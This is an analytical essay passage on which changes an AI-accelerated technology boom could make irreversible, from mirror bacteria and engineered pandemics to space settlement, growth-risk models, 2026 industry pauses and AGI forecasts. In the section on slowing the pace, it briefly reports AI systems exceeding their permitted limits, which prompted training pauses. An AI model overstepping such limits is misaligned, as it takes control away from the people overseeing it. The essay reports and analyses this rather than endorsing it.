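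Mirror bacteria would have a handicap, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and people could engineer mirror bacteria to digest ordinary sugars.

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The evidence comes from single molecules, and settling the question would require making the bacteria, which they want to prevent. Still, wrongly ignoring the warning would do far more harm than wrongly heeding it. Science would lose little by not making mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

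Nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Chemists can make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA thousands of letters long, but a bacterial genome has at least hundreds of thousands of letters. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said that she could list the remaining steps and that none depends on a breakthrough that might never happen. Members of the group estimated in Think Global Health that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

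The work would take money and lengthy laboratory research, but not a large industrial base. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI can speed up research at most fourfold if half of a field's budget goes on things AI can't improve. Even a fourfold speedup would cut 10 to 30 years to between 2.5 and 7.5.

Once mirror bacteria were established in the wild, nobody could realistically remove them. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. These might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem while the bacteria kept evolving. Scientists could try to make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it fairly easily.

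Policymakers have responded quickly to a danger at least a decade away. ECOticias's *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026 that supports work on mirror molecules but calls for clear limits on organisms that can reproduce. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that the White House approved new rules for risky biology on 20 July. The rules end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and the definition explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of government agencies will monitor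 biology that uses AI. The policy does not ban funding for that work.

A funding rule doesn't stop a privately funded laboratory or one in another country. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the RAND researchers' strategy, which puts cooperation with China first and treats secrecy as unworkable and destabilising. It also notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria now. If they are right, a ban would affect very few people's current work.

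### Engineered pandemics

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. They think that without substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth.

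Even that might not cause extinction. If 99.9% of people died, about 8 million would survive, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population before farming. The deaths would be irreversible, but civilisation might recover if the survivors could find each other, grow food and keep the disease from returning.

Such a pandemic would require neither an industrial explosion nor a general speedup, so the main question about AI is how far it lowers the skill required. In the only randomised trial of this, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave some laboratory novices access to AI models and others access only to the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

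This is some evidence that access to a chatbot doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But the trial had only 153 participants, and the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so it could not have ruled out that AI doubled the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The participants were also novices, so the result has little bearing on how much AI might help trained scientists or a government weapons programme.

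Defence could improve quickly too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new pathogens, and installing lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. Most of these measures rely more on manufacturing and organisation than on discoveries, so governments could begin before any speedup. The new American rules also cover research that reconstructs eradicated or extinct agents, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Someone might use such research to bring back smallpox.

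### Cooling or heating the planet

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, sulphur from the volcano reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. *Solar geoengineering* would imitate this by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It would require a fleet of aircraft able to carry heavy loads to about 20 kilometres, but no scientific breakthrough. Published cost estimates start at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. The difficulties are reaching political agreement and testing the effects on rainfall, which can only be done on the Earth's own atmosphere.

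People could stop spraying at any time, and the particles would fall out of the air within a couple of years, but the greenhouse gases would remain. If the particles had been offsetting one degree of warming, most of that degree would return within ten or twenty years, on top of continuing warming, now about a quarter of a degree per decade. Crops, forests and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if the warming had been gradual. To stop safely, a government would have to reduce the spraying over several decades or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

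In 2018, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that such a shock was less likely than many people feared. Because particles linger, countries would have months to restart the spraying after an interruption, and several could keep spare aircraft ready. These safeguards would protect against an accident or an attack on one airbase, but they offer less protection against a war or pandemic that disabled every country capable of taking over. Faster technological progress could make geoengineering easier to reverse, since cheap carbon dioxide removal would let governments end it without the rebound.

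Waste heat could warm the planet far more than greenhouse gases have. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet's effective temperature would rise by tens of degrees. This would require enough industrial growth to double present energy use about 12 times, as well as working fusion power. Even after people switched off the plants, ice sheets would take thousands of years to regrow, and extinct species would not come back.

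### Changing whole ecosystems

In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, multiplied into many millions, and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Nobody has found a way to remove them. People can therefore change an ecosystem irreversibly without advanced technology. Better technology might reverse this change, if biologists learned to build a gene drive for toads.

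Deliberate changes can also be good. The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. Over half a century, governments cleared it from North and Central America by releasing enormous numbers of sterile males, which left wild females without offspring. Since 2023, however, it has spread back through Central America into Mexico. The barrier against the flies needed constant upkeep, and a lapse was enough to let them return. A gene drive might have made the eradication permanent, but it might also have made any mistake in the plan permanent.

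Cheap robots and constant monitoring could let people attempt much larger projects, such as removing invasive predators from a continent or controlling the worst diseases of wild animals. Ecologists would still have to learn how these projects affect prey, plants and soil. Those effects take years to appear and may differ from place to place. Faster thinking would help ecologists analyse the results but would not make the effects appear sooner.

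### Reaching other stars and galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy people could ever reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to build anything nature can, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help.

Armstrong and Sandberg think a 30-gram machine carrying AI and blueprints could use the rock of an asteroid to make more machines like itself, much as a small acorn weighing about a gram grows into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for its mass is 500 tonnes, the mass of the self-copying part of a probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

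Most of the machine's launch mass is the fuel it needs to slow down when it arrives. A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would provide the initial speed.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
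| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These launch times assume that people have surrounded the sun with mirrors and can use a third of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the mirrors from material mined on Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the energy would go to launching mined material into space, where factories would take five years to turn it into more collectors. These would beam power back for more mining. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

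The six hours therefore come after three decades of construction. Without the mirrors, launching one 35-tonne probe would take as much energy as people now use in about a year and a half. Armstrong and Sandberg also expected the necessary AI and self-copying machines over "the next few millennia", not this century. For them to arrive this century, a technology explosion would have to speed up their development, and an industrial explosion would have to supply the energy.

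They admit that their claim to be conservative is weakest for the fission rocket. If it were half as efficient, the probe would have to be about 300 times as heavy, at some 9,500 tonnes, according to the relativistic rocket equation. But the launches would still take less than a week. The size of the self-copying machine matters more. With the 500-tonne version, powering all the launches takes 938 years for fission probes and 11,400 years for fusion probes. That rules out finishing the launches this century, but not starting them, because each heavy fission probe needs only about two minutes of the mirrors' output.

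Dust is another difficulty. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 of their fastest probes to each galaxy so that one arrives. They concede that the probes may have to leave from staging posts roughly ten thousand light years outside our galaxy, because there is much more dust inside it than between galaxies. No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, or one that still works after millions of years in space. Engineers would have to test reliability over far shorter periods and hope that the results held for longer ones.

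### Would the first to arrive keep it?

Launching a space probe becomes irreversible very quickly. If a probe leaves at 99% of light speed and its owners change their minds a year later, a radio signal will take another 99 years to catch it. Even then, the probe will stop only if its builders designed it to obey the signal. A guest on 80,000 Hours suggested that humanity might want to settle some rules for all its descendants before it is too dispersed to coordinate.

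In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill writes that if star systems went to whoever arrived first and were easy to defend, the groups most powerful at the start of settlement could keep nearly all resources indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed allocation could make a mistake permanent.

A decisive race could also take place within the solar system. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country or company that captured much of the rest could dominate everyone else without attacking anybody or making anybody poorer. Rivals could still threaten the leader's factories on Earth, though. This dominance would be a political form of irreversibility, lasting only as long as the leader could hold off or outbuild everyone else.

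The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the moon or any other body in space, by occupation or otherwise. It is less clear about who owns material that a company has mined, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that clear rules would still help, because other countries would be more willing to stop a land grab that plainly broke them. But those countries would have to act before the leader's advantage became too large.

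A settlement in another star system might also be easy to destroy, even if it was hard to conquer. A defender has a whole star's energy and can scatter dust in the path of fast ships, while an attacker must bring everything across light years of empty space. But a one-kilogram object at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, and a planet can't dodge it. If destruction is easy, arriving first might settle who could use a star system without making anyone's hold on it secure.

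### Human extinction

Human extinction is the standard example of an irreversible change because it removes everyone who might want to undo it. Survivors of a war or a dictatorship can rebuild, even if it takes centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of every living human, and distinguishes it from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence. Because people live in many different places and conditions, an argument that something would cause extinction must explain both mass death and why no group anywhere would escape, adapt and have children.

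Even human extinction might be physically reversible if human DNA and capable AI systems survived, because the AI systems might be able to create people again. Humanity would then stay extinct only if the systems never learned how to do this or chose not to.

MacAskill doubts the common assumption that human extinction would leave our part of the universe without any civilisation. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this region.

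If both chances were exactly 50%, the region would stay empty in a quarter of the cases where humans went extinct. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would then raise the chance of some civilisation here by only a quarter of a point. For someone who valued the replacements as much as humanity, preventing extinction would therefore have about 75% less long-term benefit. MacAskill suspects that most people would think the replacements worse, which would make the reduction smaller. A later civilisation also wouldn't bring back the people who had died, or their languages and cultures.

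His probabilities are guesses. Complex animals have existed for more than 500 million years, and only one lineage has built a technological civilisation. The cause of our extinction also matters, because mirror bacteria might kill many of the mammals that could otherwise have replaced us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that alien probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us from 388 million galaxies. Nobody has seen any sign of aliens, which suggests that civilisations able and willing to expand are rare, though some could still arrive in the billions of years to come.

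In the table below, the speedup counts as needed if the change would probably not be feasible this century without it.

| Change | Missing technology | Main obstacle | Form of irreversibility | Is the speedup needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drive that alters a wild insect | Drives that overcome resistance | Field experiments and permission | Practical | No |
| Mirror bacteria in the wild | Bacteria built from non-living parts, and mirror genomes | Laboratory experiments | Practical; physical for species that die out | No, but it would bring the date forward |
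| Engineered pandemic | Varies with the pathogen | Practical laboratory skill | Physical for the dead; survivors might rebuild | No |
| Solar geoengineering | High-altitude aircraft | Political agreement and limited testing | Reversible, but stopping suddenly is costly | No |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by tens of degrees | Cheap fusion power | Industrial scale | Physical for lost species; practical for ice sheets | Yes |
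| Introducing or removing species | None for simple cases; ecological prediction for large ones | Slow experiments | Practical; physical if a species dies out | No |
| One group taking most of the solar system's resources | Self-copying factories in space | Industrial scale | Political | Yes |
| Settling other stars and galaxies | Self-copying probes and giant launchers | Industrial scale and long-term reliability | Physical once probes are beyond recall | Yes |
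| Human extinction | Varies with the cause | Reaching every surviving group | Physical, unless AI systems could recreate people | No, but it would add possible causes |

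## Does a faster pace itself make irreversible change more likely?

A faster pace could matter even for changes that would become feasible without it, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. It makes dangerous or permanent options available sooner and gives people less time to decide what to do about each one.

If the ability to make an irreversible change arrives in 2045 instead of 2120, someone is more likely to use it this century, because otherwise no one would have it before 2100. But the chance that someone ever uses it rises only if haste leads to worse decisions or weaker defences, and it could fall if a faster pace shortens the dangerous period.

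### A century of history in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process sped up tenfold, including how fast diplomats think and talk, the same events would happen faster. The argument that speed is dangerous therefore holds only if some processes lag behind, most likely human thought and institutions with fixed schedules, such as legislatures. They compare the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

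In their compressed version of 1925 to 2025, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

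The example shows how much can depend on having time to think, but the pace of events is different from the pace of invention. The length of the crisis depended on how fast ships sailed, messages travelled and leaders decided. Faster invention would not necessarily have changed any of these. It would have shortened the time between the first atomic bombs and the crisis from 17 years to about 20 months, leaving governments less time to learn to live with the weapons.

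A shorter crisis would also have left fewer hours for an accident to start a war. Arkhipov's confrontation with his captain and the shooting down of an American spy plane over Cuba both happened on the twelfth day. One participant's opinion about one crisis isn't enough to tell whether having less time to think would have raised the risk of war more than the shorter exposure lowered it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. Squeezing a century's dangers into a decade would make each year ten times as risky even if the total risk stayed the same.

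### Defences that lag behind

Institutions learn much of what they know about new technologies by using them and correcting mistakes. Suppose a chemical does damage that takes ten years to appear. If production grows by 7% a year, annual output about doubles before the damage appears. If an automated industry doubles production every year, annual output grows about a thousandfold in the same time.

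Better science could give earlier warning of damage. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, 11 years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But governments agreed to phase the chemicals out only after the hole appeared. AI could make such predictions much more common, but they would help less if governments still waited to see the damage before acting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes political institutions as very slow.

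Physical defences can lag too. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first Americans outside trials received a vaccine 11 months later, so instant design would have saved only a few days.

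In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping pace. But Chan and colleagues note that a defending organisation may still need people to approve and install each fix. The order in which technologies arrive also matters, because AI that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous if it comes before reliable safeguards against misuse.

### Small leads and first strikes

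If two companies improve at the same steady rate, a lead of four months gives the leader the same proportional advantage every year. If growth accelerates, the same four-month lead gives a larger advantage over time. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4, software efficiency starts by tripling each year. A four-month lead then makes the leader's software about 1.5 times as efficient as its rival's. By the time the leader's progress is ten times faster than at the start, the same lead makes its software about 16 times as efficient.

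The rival still reaches the same level four months later. A 16-fold advantage becomes permanent only if the leader can use it within those months to stop the rival from catching up. Chan and colleagues worry that this could happen in military research, such as cyberwarfare, and that rivals might threaten or attack the leader first.

A country that leads in technology might have its own reasons to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a nuclear-armed state that develops a missile defence that lets it attack without fear of retaliation. If it expects other powers to build the same defence soon, it may feel pressure to attack while it still has the advantage. Slower progress would leave more time to negotiate, but it would also leave the other powers vulnerable for longer.

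Competition can also make companies and countries less careful, because those that take shortcuts on safety may get ahead and others may lower their standards to keep up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

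### What else could speed up

AI could give people more decisions to make, but it could also help them decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI advisers could forecast the effects of policies, check arguments and find agreements that negotiators had missed. Two governments could each entrust their secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would work out a deal, report only its terms, and forget everything else. A leader with such help might decide better in a day than Kennedy's advisers could in a week, provided she trusted the advice and had time to understand it.

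AI could also speed up AI safety research. Chan and colleagues think AI may surpass humans in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. Faster progress in a field where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable.

Leads may also be hard to keep, because technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open AI models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. This makes it harder for a single group to take control, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent, because many more people have the same dangerous capability.

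### When growth shortens a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the most developed case that speed can reduce risk. They study catastrophes that cause human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. They add up this hazard over every level of technology the world passes through:

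total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−total hazard). Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the total hazard. A dangerous period with a 0.2% yearly risk carries a total risk of nearly 10% if it lasts 50 years, but about 1% if it lasts five.

The pace of progress can affect whether a catastrophe eventually happens only if the yearly risk falls towards zero. If the risk never falls below some fixed level, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace. Stopping progress at today's level would not help, because the world would face today's risks indefinitely.

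Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard could fall because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their second model, a planner decides how much consumption to sacrifice to reduce the risk from new technology. At first the planner accepts growing risk in return for growing wealth. Later, extra consumption matters less to people and they have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls.

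Survival is possible in this model under two conditions. First, it must be technically possible to reduce the hazard as technology advances without cutting consumption below its current level. Second, the value of extra wealth must decline quickly enough that each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is currently 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The same equation implies that developing all future technology ten times as fast would raise it to at least 96%. A benefit this large is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, since they chose several of the numbers to make the illustration clear.

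### When the result reverses

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that shrinks only with time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This formalizes MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that people and institutions will not keep up with technology.

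The result can also reverse if the danger comes from introducing technologies rather than living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind of danger *transition risk* and the second *state risk*. Suppose that moving m times as fast multiplies the yearly transition risk by m^ζ. The transition takes 1/m as long, so the total risk is multiplied by m^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as when each new invention carries its own fixed chance of disaster, speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, a tenfold speedup makes the total risk ten times as large.

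When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed may be faster than today's but much slower than an explosion. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's pace, state risk adds four points of hazard over some range of technology and transition risk adds one, for a total of five. At twice the pace, the total falls to four (two from each), the lowest possible. At ten times the pace, it rises to 10.4, almost all of it from transition risk.

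In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate may be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed. So the model is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show whether a century of progress in a decade would be too fast.

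A good policy response widens the range of cases in which speed helps, because greater danger leads the planner to spend more on safety. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates this effect, because it treats each safety measure as covering every experiment under way. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. They also warn that bad enough policy could overturn the result. Companies or countries in a race have no single planner to set the level of safety for all of them.

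Another difficulty is that a society that gets rich in ten years may not change its attitude to safety that quickly. In a 2020 discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think in decades.

The argument for faster progress is strongest when a danger persists until a defence is developed, as with nuclear standoffs or the ability to make pathogens. It is weaker for loss of control over AI or a seizure of power during a brief technological lead, because the speed of the transition is part of the danger in those cases.

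How researchers use their time may matter as much as how much they have. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, slowing capability research lengthens exposure to each level of AI but gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

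Gan's scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month period of very rapid progress. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the chance to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. If the initial chance is 25%, the same shift reduces it to 14%. Either way, this shift cuts the total hazard by about half, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. Gan built the scenario from other people's risk judgements, so these figures are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

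### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has value if people will learn more later. An irreversible choice gives up that value, so comparing only its expected benefits and costs is not enough.

Suppose a government is considering a gene drive that would stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. It estimates a 60% chance that the drive will work well, for a benefit of 100, and a 40% chance that it will damage ecosystems, for a loss of 120. Releasing it now has an expected value of 12 (60 − 48), which seems to favour release.

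Now suppose that five years of research would show which outcome to expect, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. The government would then release the drive only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 54 (0.6 × 90). If the government could undo a harmful release with a total loss of 5, releasing the drive immediately would be worth 58 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5), so waiting is the better choice only when a harmful release is irreversible.

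The result depends on learning something during the delay and on nobody else acting first. Waiting is no longer the better choice if there is more than a 50% chance that a careless group will release a worse drive in the meantime, with an expected value of −30. Faster progress could lower that chance if AI completes the research in one year instead of five, or raise it by giving many more people access to the technology.

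Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. At malaria's present death toll, a five-year delay to a campaign that would have ended the disease would result in about 3 million more deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument for waiting is strongest when a choice is permanent, delay does little harm and useful evidence is expected soon. These conditions fit dividing up other star systems much better than releasing a new malaria treatment.

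### Can anyone slow the pace?

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, mostly after finding that their systems had exceeded permitted limits. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume training its most capable models once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

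These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Companies can also easily withdraw a promise to pause. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

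Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a global agreement. He added that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

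One company could not achieve such a delay alone. If open models are only four months behind and one company stopped for a year, anyone could probably download a better model than its best by the end of that year. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Other companies were more supportive than governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

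On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the Associated Press described as one to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but none of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, with another exchange due by November. Like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the channel could make a crisis less likely to escalate, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

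Any such agreement would need inspectors who could tell whether the parties were complying. Gan notes that large amounts of computing power are easy to detect and that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since the same work may contribute to both. Chan and colleagues suggest capping how much AI capabilities may rise in a set period and preparing ways to pause particular automated research projects. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

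Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible development, and that this pushes its rivals to race too.

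## How soon could this happen, and how likely is it this century?

The time governments have to agree on a slower pace depends on when AI can do most research. Central forecasts for this and similar milestones range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that range comes from forecasters predicting different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest forecast from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

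| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
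| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

### What the forecasts measure

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

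Multiplying these figures by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Asking what a panel will agree on is slightly different from asking what will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the LEAP panel after criticism of how it had presented a question of the first kind.

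The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart and hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Also, only about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and staff of leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

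Under a looser definition, AGI may already have arrived. In an October poll of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that it had. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. On Metaculus, the median date for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years before the median date for a general one.

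Some evidence addresses whether a rapid speedup is possible, but not how soon or how likely it is. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts. All but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk.

### Dates from extending trends

Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons. They tentatively suggest that by mid-2028, AI systems will complete tasks that take human experts several months, which would include many AI research projects.

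Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over two years. If the horizon keeps doubling every three months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring 2026, it reaches about four years of human work by July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did at first, it reaches only about six weeks. "Several months" corresponds to a doubling about every five months, so the July 2028 forecast is cautious compared with the recent trend. However, the forecast is for AI succeeding half the time on test tasks, and companies' own research is messier.

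In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model assumes that the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus 1, grows exponentially.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the speedup would be 20-fold at the milestone. He also estimated that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which puts the milestone at about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, roughly his lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, a figure he derives from staff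 surveys at Anthropic, the date would be late 2027. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers today, which is disputed.

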